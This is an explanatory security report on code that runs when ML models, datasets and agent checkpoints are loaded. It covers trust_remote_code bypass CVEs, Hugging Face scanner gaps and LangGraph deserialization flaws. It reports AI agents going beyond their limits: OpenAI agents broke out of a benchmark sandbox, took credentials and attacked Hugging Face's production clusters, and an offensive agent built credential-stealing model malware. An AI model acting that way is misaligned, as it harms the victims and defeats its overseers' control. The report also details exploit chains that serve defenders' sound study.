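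Fixes also take time to reach users. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads in the three weeks after the release of version 3.9.0 in March 2025. The new version was downloaded most, but the next two most downloaded were both from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. They treat this as only a hint of slow adoption.

### What Hugging Face's scanners made of the files

A hub's scanners might catch a malicious file that a framework would let through. To test this, the researchers uploaded a demonstration file for each of the six flaws to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the CVEs became public. Each file opened a command line on the machine that loaded it, and the researchers did not try to disguise the files. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious Lambda layer, or no Lambda layer.

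Hugging Face ran four scanners on each file: a pickle scanner, the general antivirus ClamAV, and model scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. It labeled each file with the most severe result. Three of the six files received the label "Unsafe". Only Protect AI's scanner caught the first Keras flaw, and JFrog's scanner reported no issue with the same file. Protect AI had already added new detection rules, and Hugging Face had used that CVE as an example when announcing them.

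Hugging Face labeled the two `.skops` files "Safe", although loading them gave an attacker control of the machine. None of the scanners supported the format. JFrog's returned "not a model" and Protect AI's returned "No issue", and Hugging Face treated these results as evidence of safety. The gap is harder to excuse because Hugging Face itself recommends Skops for scikit-learn models. Meanwhile, models with a harmless Lambda layer were labeled "Unsafe" in both Keras formats.

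A test with so few files can't establish a detection rate, and scanning has changed since. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* mentions that Hugging Face announced the addition of VirusTotal, another malware-scanning service, in October 2025. But the test favoured the scanners, since the flaws were public and the files undisguised. Labelling an unsupported file "Safe" is also a mistake regardless of sample size.

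### What practitioners believed

The researchers recruited survey participants through social media and by contacting people in machine learning directly, without telling them that the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only those 53. Thirty-three gave machine learning or AI as their main field, and nine gave cybersecurity.

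The 53 participants rated how comfortable they would be, from 1 to 10, running short scripts that loaded a shared model. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5, and 44 participants were concerned about arbitrary code execution. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight were concerned. Four of those eight were cybersecurity specialists, so 40 of the 44 non-specialists did not see this risk.

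For PyTorch, switching to the weights-only loader raised average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 and reduced the number of participants concerned about code execution from 28 to 13. Participants were more comfortable with PyTorch's unrestricted pickle loader than with Keras when safe mode was off, although both can run any code a file contains. The most likely explanation is the wording, since turning off "safe mode" sounds more dangerous than turning off "weights only". The scripts also differed in other ways, so the survey is not conclusive on this point. Of the 53 participants, 39 said that using a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

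Some of that extra comfort is justified, since safe mode stops the simplest attack on a `.keras` file. The sample is small and self-selected, and Digregorio and colleagues call the findings indicative rather than representative. Still, the change for Keras is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹ in a paired test), and participants' comfort rose well beyond what safe mode's protection justifies.

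### Does the format matter, then?

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. This is right if "format" means the notation, such as JSON. Keras, Skops and XGBoost all use JSON, but only Keras and Skops let a file specify the Python functions or classes that the loader will use. A user therefore learns almost nothing about the risk from knowing that a file is JSON.

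A format's safety still depends heavily on what it allows a file to express. The researchers did not look for flaws in ONNX or XGBoost's JSON, which are more restrictive but can also restore a complete model, so the study doesn't show that every self-contained format is unsafe. It shows that a format flexible enough to rebuild arbitrary Python objects is only as safe as the checks in its loader, and that those checks failed repeatedly in Keras and Skops, both serious attempts at safe loading. Each Keras fix narrowed what a name in the file could refer to. Enough such fixes would make Keras's format nearly as restrictive as ONNX, and its users would lose the custom layers that made it attractive.

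The conclusion is weaker for formats that store only weights. The study found no flaws in them, but it did not look for any, and it left out Safetensors because the frameworks' official documentation didn't recommend it. Formats made for large language models, such as GGUF, were also outside its scope. The researchers note that people mostly run these models without changing their structure, so a restrictive format limits them less.

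The design of number-only files is therefore a strong argument for using them, although the software that reads them may still have ordinary parsing bugs. They protect the user when the code that defines the model's structure is already part of a library the user trusts, but not when it comes from the same repository as the weights.

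## The fake Llama model of November 2026: code shipped beside the weights

Some publishers put Python files, called remote code, in a repository next to the weights so that people can load models whose structure no standard library supports. In November 2026 an AI agent published a fake Llama model that used remote code to steal credentials.

### How a configuration file starts a Python program

Hugging Face's transformers library loads a model through a function called `from_pretrained`. The function first downloads the model's configuration file, `config.json`, to determine which Python class to build. The library already includes the classes for well-known models such as Llama. For other models, an `auto_map` entry in `config.json` can name a class in one of the repository's own Python files. The library downloads and imports that file, and importing it executes its code. The library needs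 the class before it can load the weights, so the repository's code runs before the library reads any weights.

This happens only if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`. The default is `False`, and a model that needs its own code fails to load. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has the same setting. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the Diffusers error message, which names the file containing the custom code, links to it for inspection, and gives the argument that would allow it to run.

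Users are supposed to read the code before they allow it, but the library can't check whether they have. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` also doesn't limit what the code can do. A developer who writes this setting into a script accepts remote code from every model the script loads, including models published after the script was written. An agent that loads models through such a script is never asked whether to allow their code.

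### Three routes to the same payload

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. On November 24, a new Hugging Face account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, a name that suggests an adapted version of a small Llama model. The upload contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights.

The attacker prepared three ways for the repository to run code. The configuration pointed to malicious Python files. Two pickle files, one in an older PyTorch format, contained the same payload. The chat template was written to escape Jinja's sandbox, which restricts what a template can do. A default setting guarded against each method.

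| Route | Default that stops it | When the default doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Python files named in the configuration | `trust_remote_code=False` in transformers and diffusers | A user or script has set it to `True` |
| Pickle files | `weights_only=True`, the default since PyTorch 2.6 | PyTorch is older, or a program has turned the setting off |
| Chat template | Sandboxed template rendering in transformers | A different program fills in the template with plain Jinja |

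Someone who loaded the model with current versions of transformers and PyTorch on their default settings was safe from all three. But those default protections come from different programs, and a machine may have only some of them. For example, the SGLang server in CERT/CC's April case filled in templates without a sandbox, so transformers' protection would not have helped it.

Once running, the payload read its own process's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, where operators often keep API keys and passwords. It also read the environment of the first process in the container, the isolated space where a server program typically runs. A container usually receives its secrets at startup, so the first process may hold keys that the loading process lacks. The payload then looked for a Kubernetes service-account token, which lets a program in a container make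 requests to the system managing the cluster. Finally, it recorded details of the machine, including its running processes, disks, network routes and GPUs.

The payload saved the results as a new file in the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, using a write token in its code, so the attacker didn't need a separate server to receive them. A firewall that allowed connections only to Hugging Face, so that the machine could download models, would still have let the stolen data out unless it also blocked uploads.

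### The agent that ran its own malware

The payload first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had created it. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent made for offensive security work, had built, uploaded and tested the model as part of a task. According to ThreatRoundup, this copy of ARTEX used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

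During the test, the payload collected the agent's own secrets and sent them to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. They included the agent's OpenAI API key, database login details, and task list. The leaked data also showed that the agent was running a phishing server, a pool of relays that route traffic through home internet connections, and a machine for receiving requests from servers the agent had tricked into contacting it.

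The payload took these secrets directly from the environment in which GPT-5.4 was working, as it would have done on a victim's machine, so they leaked without GPT-5.4 writing any of them out. This is the clearest evidence in the case that the payload could steal an agent's secrets, because the agent was real and its credentials worked.

### A second model, with no weights

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model appeared, the account, now under a new username, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it.

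A scanner that inspects pickle files had nothing to inspect here because the malicious code was in Python files, which legitimate models with unusual structures also have. As with the Skops files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe", the lack of a warning was little evidence that the model was safe to load. However, the second model depended on the user allowing remote code, so the default setting would have stopped it.

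Its payload was also more specific. It searched for a particular folder of models, Hugging Face's local cache, and the connection settings for two databases and a messaging system. ThreatRoundup notes that this combination looks like the setup of one model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a target in mind.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day: the two models, the nine tests, and two repositories apparently meant for stolen data. Those last two were empty, and JFrog knows of no outside victim. Others could still have run the code, since a machine that blocked the upload would have left no trace in those repositories. But the models were online for less than a day, and anyone who loaded them with default settings in up-to-date libraries was protected.

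### Diffusers: a check in the wrong place

That protection depends on `trust_remote_code=False` actually preventing remote code from running. Earlier in 2026, researchers found several ways around it.

On July 27, Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of the security company Zafran published their findings on diffusers, a library downloaded about seven million times a month. A fix had by then been available for almost three months, in version 0.38.0. Zaban and Shani date that release to April 30, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives May 1. The CVE records appeared later in May.

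When a user loads a model, diffusers first downloads the repository and checks whether it requires custom code. If it does and the user has not allowed custom code, loading stops. Otherwise, a later step rereads the configuration from the downloaded copy, determines which Python file to use, and imports it. The two steps tested for custom code separately, so code could run without permission if the first missed it and the second found it.

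In CVE-2026-44827, the setting for a custom pipeline (the code that coordinates a model's components) held Python's `None` if the user didn't name one. The import step converted this to text and looked for a file called `None.py`, but the check did not. A repository containing that file could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loaded it in the normal way. The user might not notice, since the file could also return a fully working pipeline. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* lists version 0.37.0 as affected, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-41* (2026) confirms the fix in 0.38.0.

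CVE-2026-45804 was a timing flaw in Diffusers. The library downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. Each request fetched the latest version, so if the publisher changed the repository between the two, the library checked one version and ran code from another. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, too short to hit a chosen victim reliably. But an attacker who repeatedly made the change to a popular model could expect some downloads to fall within the gap. The attack failed if the user already had all the files or had requested a specific revision (one fixed version of the repository).

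OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-44513, which a GitHub user named Vancir reported. It has three variants:

- A user loads a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another. The check searched the first repository's files, although the code was in the second.
- A user loads a model from a local folder and a custom pipeline from the Hub. The check was part of the download function, which the library never called for a local model.
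- A user loads a model from a local folder that contains custom code for one of its components. Again, the check never ran.

The first two variants affect only users who ask for a pipeline from the attacker's repository, so they are less serious than the filename flaw. The third matters more than it might appear, because even a fairly careful organisation, one that downloads models once, stores them and loads them from its own disk, had no check on its models at this point.

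All versions of diffusers before 0.38.0 have this flaw. The fix moved the check into the function that fetches every piece of custom code, whether from the Hub or a local folder. This is a better design than correcting each variant separately, because the check will also cover any new code path that reaches that function.

### Transformers: a setting that named someone else's code

Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in the transformers library, without putting Python files in the model's repository. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw to three design decisions that were each fairly harmless alone.

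First, transformers copied every field in `config.json` onto an object in memory, including fields with the same names as the library's private settings. Second, one of those private settings determined which code computed attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a model's input to one another. The developers had protected only the public version of this setting. Third, if the setting's value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded a Python package from that repository and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face had added this feature to give users faster attention code.

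An attacker could therefore publish a model with ordinary weights and one extra line in its configuration, and keep the malicious code in a second repository. The code ran before `from_pretrained` returned the model. Reading all the Python in the model's repository would not have revealed it.

The affected versions are less clear than for diffusers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) reproduces the official record, which covers "all versions" before 5.3.0. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, limits it to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x because earlier ones lacked the vulnerable code, and adds that the user must have installed the optional `kernels` package. Pluto's narrower range is probably right, since it follows from the code's history, but version 5.3.0 fixes the flaw either way.

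Pluto's count of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over roughly six months greatly overstates the number of machines at risk. The attack also required the `kernels` package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto argues that this requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because servers with GPUs are the most likely to have the package and often hold valuable credentials. That is a fair point about who was exposed, but it doesn't justify using the larger number to measure exposure.

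Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, within ten days of Pluto's report. The fix blocked the private attention setting and a similar one, and made the library require `trust_remote_code=True` before loading attention code from outside an official Hugging Face organisation. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, since developers may not foresee every dangerous field. The `trust_remote_code=True` requirement partly addresses this concern, because it applies however an attacker sets the value.

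Users were slower to learn of the problem. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine changes, without saying that it allowed code execution. The CVE record appeared on May 24, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up around 23 percent of weekly downloads.

### More gaps in the same setting

Pluto compares its discovery with a PyTorch flaw from April 2025 that let a crafted file run code despite `weights_only=True`. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a separate flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 that affected the LightGlue model type. A nested part of the repository's configuration could override the user's choice, so a user who had explicitly set `trust_remote_code=False` could still run the repository's code.

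Zaban and Shani found a related weakness that affects users who have allowed remote code. In some cases, transformers reads the configuration from one version of a repository and the Python file from a newer one. A user might inspect and approve harmless code, then run different code. The library prints a warning about the new file but runs it anyway. Requesting a specific revision of the code avoids the problem.

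CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw, which had no fix when the report appeared on September 1. A transformers function for custom text generation saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking permission to run it. If the user declined, the library did not run the file but left it on disk. CERT/CC warns that a later load of a trusted model might pick up the saved file if the two share a cache.

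| CVE | Library | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers | 0.37.0 named in the record | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with `kernels`, according to Pluto Security; all before 5.3.0 in the official record | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | transformers | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | None as of September 1, 2026 |

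The default is still useful. It blocks the ordinary use of `auto_map`, which the fake Llama model relied on, so an attacker needs a flaw that the victim hasn't patched to get past it. Hugging Face also fixed the diffusers flaws and CVE-2026-4372 as vulnerabilities, whereas Google declined to treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary. But a company whose only rule is "never set `trust_remote_code=True`" would have been exposed to several of these flaws even if it always followed that rule.

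### The fake privacy filter

Some attackers ask the user to run the code. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the main difference was an instruction to run one of two files, `start.bat` or `loader.py`. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. No model-loading library was involved, so the settings discussed above offered no protection. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten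 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Pluto Security cites the download figure without this caution, as evidence that malicious models can reach a mass audience. The trending position does show that an attacker could make a malicious repository very visible, but nobody knows how many people downloaded it or ran the files.

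## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: code execution while a dataset was being processed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems by uploading malicious datasets, which one of the company's own services opened automatically.

The agents were running OpenAI models, which OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such work. The agents broke out of their isolated test environment and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material related to the benchmark. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI (2026) identified its own models five days later. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *Brief independent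 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

All of these models were on the attacking side. Hugging Face's service did not need to run a language model to open the datasets, and the same files would have worked if a person had uploaded them.

### Two accounts of the way in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that a malicious dataset had exploited two ways of running code on a worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets. They were "a remote-code dataset loader" and template injection in the dataset's configuration. The loader sounds much like the remote code in the fake Llama model.

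Hugging Face's technical timeline of July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the first route differently. According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), both routes went through the same loader, which followed a dataset's configuration. The first route only read files on the worker, while the second used template injection to run code.

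The later account is the better one to follow because Hugging Face wrote it after recovering the agents' logs from a server the agents had used as a base. OpenAI's technical report describes the same two steps. The two accounts are not fully independent, since the companies cooperated on the investigation, but OpenAI also had its own records of what the agents did.

The correction matters for preventing similar attacks. If the dataset had contained Python files, refusing to run them would have closed the first route, but neither route in the later account needed such files.

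### How a dataset read the worker's secrets

Hugging Face lets people view the first rows of a dataset without downloading it. To do this, its worker processes open the files that users upload and return some of the contents through a public interface.

The agents first tried to make a worker fetch data from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get temporary credentials. According to the security company Elastic, this failed because Hugging Face allowed datasets to refer only to approved web addresses. That rule did not cover files on the worker's own disk.

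HDF5, a format for large numerical arrays that Keras also uses, offered a way to reach those files. An HDF5 file normally contains its own data, but a feature called external raw storage lets it use data stored in another file. Software reading the HDF5 file then opens the second file and treats its bytes as part of the array. Heber (2026), who directs the organisation that maintains HDF5, confirms that the agents' files were valid and that the feature behaved as documented.

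On July 11, an agent published a dataset whose HDF5 file pointed to the place where Linux exposes a process's environment variables. A production worker opened the dataset, read its own environment, and returned the contents as if they were rows of data. The agents used this method to obtain passwords, access tokens, and the worker's source code.

The payload in the fake Llama model also read environment variables, but it had to run code to do so. In this intrusion, the loader read them with the permissions it already had. This first step therefore involved no load-time payload in the strict sense, since none of the attacker's code had run. It still gave the agents a working credential for Hugging Face's production environment, and they shared that credential with one another.

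### How a dataset ran code

The second route used fsspec, a Python library for reading files from many kinds of storage. Its reference file system feature uses a descriptor that lists where the pieces of a dataset are stored. A descriptor can contain expressions in Jinja, the templating language that chat templates also use, and the worker evaluated them without a sandbox. An agent could therefore put instructions in the descriptor that the worker would execute as Python.

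One agent first confirmed that the method could run an operating-system command but did not run one. Later on July 11, an agent used it to run a command on a production worker. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of its agents executing their own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

The code at Hugging Face ran while the worker was still processing the dataset, so it closely fits the definition of a load-time payload. CERT/CC's SGLang case involved the same missing sandbox, but the template in that case ran only when a request reached a particular part of a model server.

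Trail of Bits had noted that attackers who hide code in a model file don't know what environment it will run in. These agents knew much more, because they had already used the file-reading flaw to read the worker's source code and settings. They could also upload a dataset, see how the production system responded and try again.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, gives the count for each day. The table combines these counts with events from the summary and OpenAI's report.

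| Date | Actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Agents take over a server elsewhere and use it as a base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Agents look for ways in and find exposed credentials of Hugging Face users |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Workers disclose files, then run code; agents take control of a machine in the cluster |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Agents reach other clusters, private data and the internal network |
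| July 13 | 1,130 | Agents access source code; Hugging Face cuts off their access |

Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing. Almost 5,000 of them came before July 11, so the total includes actions outside Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days in its infrastructure.

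Once the agents could run commands, they installed a script on the workers that fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. Like the fake Llama model's uploads, this traffic would have passed a firewall that allowed connections to Hugging Face. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

From there they relied mainly on credentials:

- **The node.** Each worker ran in a container on a node, one of the machines that make up a Kubernetes cluster. On July 11, agents used a worker's access to the cluster to gain root access, meaning full control, on a node.
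- **The cloud.** Code on a worker could contact the metadata service directly, although the rule on web addresses had blocked the earlier attempt. The service supplied temporary credentials belonging to the node.
- **The clusters.** Late on July 11, an agent found the credential of a connector that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. Because of a configuration error, the connector's account had administrator rights.
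- **The internal network.** The agents found keys for the company's private network and used them to get around restrictions on its code repositories.

The sources differ on how much access the connector's credential gave. According to noze, it gave administrator rights in several internal clusters. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a container with extensive rights in another. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative or machine-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

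The template flaw gave the agents only the rights of one worker. The rest of the damage depended on what that worker could reach, so noze is right to emphasise the connector and the exposed keys over the software flaws. According to Forkast, a news site, Hugging Face closed the two routes through the loader, blocked containers from reaching the metadata service, replaced its credentials, and gave the connector separate credentials for each cluster.

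### What the agents reached

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. The only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications. Its published packages and container images also passed its checks.

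The agents got further into the company's own systems. They read an internal database but did not change it, collected credentials for several services, and downloaded four private code repositories.

They also had permission to change some source code. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, according to noze. OpenAI, however, describes an agent that modified a private repository on July 13, opened a draft request to merge the change, and triggered the repository's automated tests. The request was closed and its branch deleted before the change reached a release. The review may have covered only what was left in the repositories afterwards, which would explain the difference. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents came closer to compromising the software supply chain than "no unauthorised commits" suggests.

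*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that an attacker may have taken some data even if the available logs show no bulk extraction. The finding on published packages and container images is firmer because Hugging Face compared them with the versions it expected, though such a comparison can't show what an attacker has read.

### Loading with nobody present

The earlier cases mostly involved model files that someone chose to load, and that person might have checked the publisher, read a warning or left a protective setting on. At Hugging Face, uploading a dataset was enough to make a production worker open it, so the agents did not have to imitate a well-known publisher or push a repository up the trending list, as the fake privacy filter's publisher apparently did.

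Any service that previews, converts, indexes or scans strangers' files works this way. An agent that finds a dataset during a task and loads it with its own tools does too, unless its developers have made it ask first. A person who approved such a load would also have had little information to judge it by, since both of the features used here are legitimate parts of data files.

Datasets can also expose files on a user's own machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute on July 24, describes a separate flaw in Datasets, a library for loading and sharing datasets. In versions up to 5.0.0, a dataset's metadata could name a file outside the dataset's folder, and the library would read that file and include its contents when the user saved the dataset or uploaded it to the hub. An agent that downloaded a dataset, cleaned it and published the result could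 therefore publish one of its own private files, even though every action it requested would look routine.

### An ordinary data-pipeline flaw?

Some security writers argue that AI had little to do with how the attacker got in. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* (RCE stands for remote code execution) makes this argument, noting that researchers had documented attacks on this kind of pipeline since 2024. The article predates the July 27 timeline, so it repeats the first account's description of a remote-code loader, but its argument doesn't depend on that detail. Elastic also calls the path "familiar", and Hugging Face acknowledges that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws.

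This description of the entry is correct. A photo service would have the same problems if it let an uploaded file refer to other files on its servers, or if it executed expressions in a caption. Defenders can therefore use methods that existed long before language models.

The argument is weaker as an account of the whole incident. Hugging Face attributes the agents' success partly to the number of paths they could test, and says that thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked. A flaw that a human attacker might never have tried is more dangerous when hundreds of agents can look for it over a weekend. But this advantage belongs to the attackers and does not make the loader's flaws specific to AI.

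Whether to call the first step an HDF5 vulnerability is also disputed. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* argues against it because external storage has been a documented feature since 1998 and the library has only the permissions of the program that uses it. The post calls the worker a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its access. Updating HDF5 would not have helped, and Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software.

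The group's claim that the incident involved no memory error in HDF5 is harder to assess, because OpenAI reports that on the same day an agent used a different HDF5 technique to make a worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory. The bug that exposed this memory may have been in code other than HDF5, and it played no part in the external-storage attack.

The group is right about who could fix the flaw in July, but Hugging Face was not the first to overlook HDF5's external storage feature. Five months earlier, GitHub's *Keras has a Local File Disclosure via HDF5 External Storage* (2026) described how a malicious Keras weights file could use it to copy a local file into a model's weights, even with safe mode on. Since two experienced teams missed the same feature, a safer default in the library would protect more people than a warning to each application. The HDF Group largely agrees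 and is working on a mode for untrusted files that denies access to outside files by default.

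## LangGraph and LangChain: an agent's saved state as the malicious file

Agents also load state that their own software saved. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways to make this saved state run code when the software read it back. Most of the flaws were in LangGraph, an open-source agent framework that extends LangChain and has more than 50 million downloads a month.

### Why agents save their state

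A language model retains no information between calls, so the software around it has to store whatever the agent will need later. According to LangChain's documentation, this saved state lets a person inspect and approve a step, lets a conversation continue from earlier messages, lets developers replay a past run, and lets an agent restart from its last successful step after a failure.

LangGraph calls each saved record a checkpoint, a word PyTorch uses for a saved model. By default, LangGraph writes checkpoints throughout a run. A simple two-step program leaves four: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each step. An identifier groups the checkpoints from one conversation into a thread.

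When a user sends another message, or a paused agent continues, the software does four things:

1. It uses the thread's identifier to find the latest checkpoint.
2. It turns the stored bytes back into objects.
3. It works out which step comes next.
4. It runs that step, which may call the model.

A load-time payload in a checkpoint would run when the program loads the checkpoint, before it calls the model again. A program typically loads its model once, when it starts, but it may load checkpoints dozens of times in a long conversation. The checkpoint also keeps changing, so checking it once doesn't show that the next version is safe.

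When an agent pauses for human approval, its saved state may wait indefinitely for an answer and must be loaded again when the agent resumes. According to LangChain, the application resumes the agent by calling it with the reviewer's answer and the same thread identifier, whether the answer is yes or no. If someone tampered with the saved state during the wait, rejecting the proposed action would load it just as approving would.

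### How a checkpoint can name a function

Besides text, an agent's state may include dates, message objects, and objects of classes that the developer wrote. LangGraph normally stores these in msgpack, a compact binary format similar to JSON.

Msgpack by itself holds only data, but it lets developers add their own types. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, describes one that LangGraph added. It consists of the name of a Python module, the name of an item in that module, and an argument. The loader imported the module and called the item with the argument. This is a sensible way to restore a date, but the loader could also call a function that runs operating-system commands.

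This flaw is CVE-2026-28277. LangGraph had switched pickle off by default for checkpoints, but an attacker could still use msgpack to make the same kind of import and call that a pickle can.

### A checkpoint that was never in the database

To exploit the msgpack flaw, an attacker has to get malicious bytes to the loader. Porat did this with a second flaw, CVE-2025-67644, in the component that stores checkpoints in SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file.

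LangGraph applications can list past checkpoints and filter them by details such as the user's name. Each filter pairs a field name with a value. The SQLite component safely sent the values to the database separately from the query, but it pasted the field names into the query's text. Anyone who could choose a field name could therefore rewrite part of the query, a flaw known as SQL injection.

The attack needs only one request, which asks for the checkpoint history and includes a malicious field name. The field name makes the database return an extra row containing bytes from the request. LangGraph treats this row as a real checkpoint and rebuilds the objects in it. Rebuilding them calls the function the attacker named, with the privileges of the agent's server.

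The forged checkpoint exists only in the query's result, so the attacker doesn't need permission to write to the database, and anyone who later inspects the stored checkpoints won't find it. The attack involves no model and doesn't require the agent to resume, because LangGraph rebuilds old checkpoints just to list them.

### Who was exposed

An application was open to this attack only if all of the following were true:

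- Its operators ran LangGraph on their own server and stored checkpoints in SQLite, using a version of that component older than 3.0.1.
- It let untrusted users request the checkpoint history and choose the filter's field names as well as its values.
- Its checkpoint loader still accepted any function named in the msgpack data.

LangChain's hosted service was not exposed because it uses the PostgreSQL database and doesn't let customers change the storage component. LangChain recommends SQLite for development rather than production, which should have reduced the number of vulnerable public servers. The 50 million monthly downloads are for the whole framework, so they are a poor estimate of how many applications met all three conditions. Porat found the same kind of injection in the component for the Redis database (CVE-2026-27022), and LangChain fixed it in February 2026.

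In GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), the maintainers doubted that the SQLite flaw gave attackers much, because users who can choose arbitrary field names probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. They accepted that the flaw could expose checkpoints that an application meant to hide. But their assessment covers only what an attacker can do to the database. An attacker who combines the injection with the msgpack flaw can take control of the server, which permission to search a database does not normally allow.

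Porat reported both flaws on November 19, 2025. LangChain fixed the injection on December 10, which was enough to break this chain, and released its change to msgpack loading on March 5, 2026.

### Related flaws, in order

These two flaws belong to a series of five that became public over about seven months.

| Published | CVE | Flaw | How the attacker's data reaches the loader | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
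| November 2025 | CVE-2025-64439 | Unsafe JSON fallback | The application saves it in the agent's state | `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.0 |
| December 2025 | CVE-2025-67644 | Field names pasted into a query | The database returns a forged row | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-27794 | Pickle fallback for cached results | The attacker writes to the cache | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.0 |
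| March 2026 | CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe msgpack loading | The attacker writes to the store, or forges a row | `langgraph` 1.0.10 and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1, in strict mode |
| June 2026 | CVE-2026-48775 | Unsafe loading of JSON checkpoints | The attacker writes to the store | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |

The first flaw in the series needed no access to the database, because the application wrote the malicious record itself. According to GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025), LangGraph tried to save state as msgpack first, but switched to JSON if the state contained certain malformed characters. The JSON loader would then treat data with a particular label as a function to call. In the demonstration, one request put malicious data into the agent's state, and the agent picked up a malformed character while working. LangGraph therefore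 saved the state as JSON. On the next request, it loaded that state and ran the attacker's command. LangChain's fix restricted what the JSON loader could build and stopped saving new checkpoints in that format.

CVE-2026-27794 affected the cache, which stores the results of individual steps so that an agent doesn't have to repeat them. According to GitHub's *LangGraph* (2026), the cache still allowed pickle when msgpack failed. Caching is off by default, and an attacker needed write access to the cache, for example through a Redis server that had weak authentication or was shared with other services.

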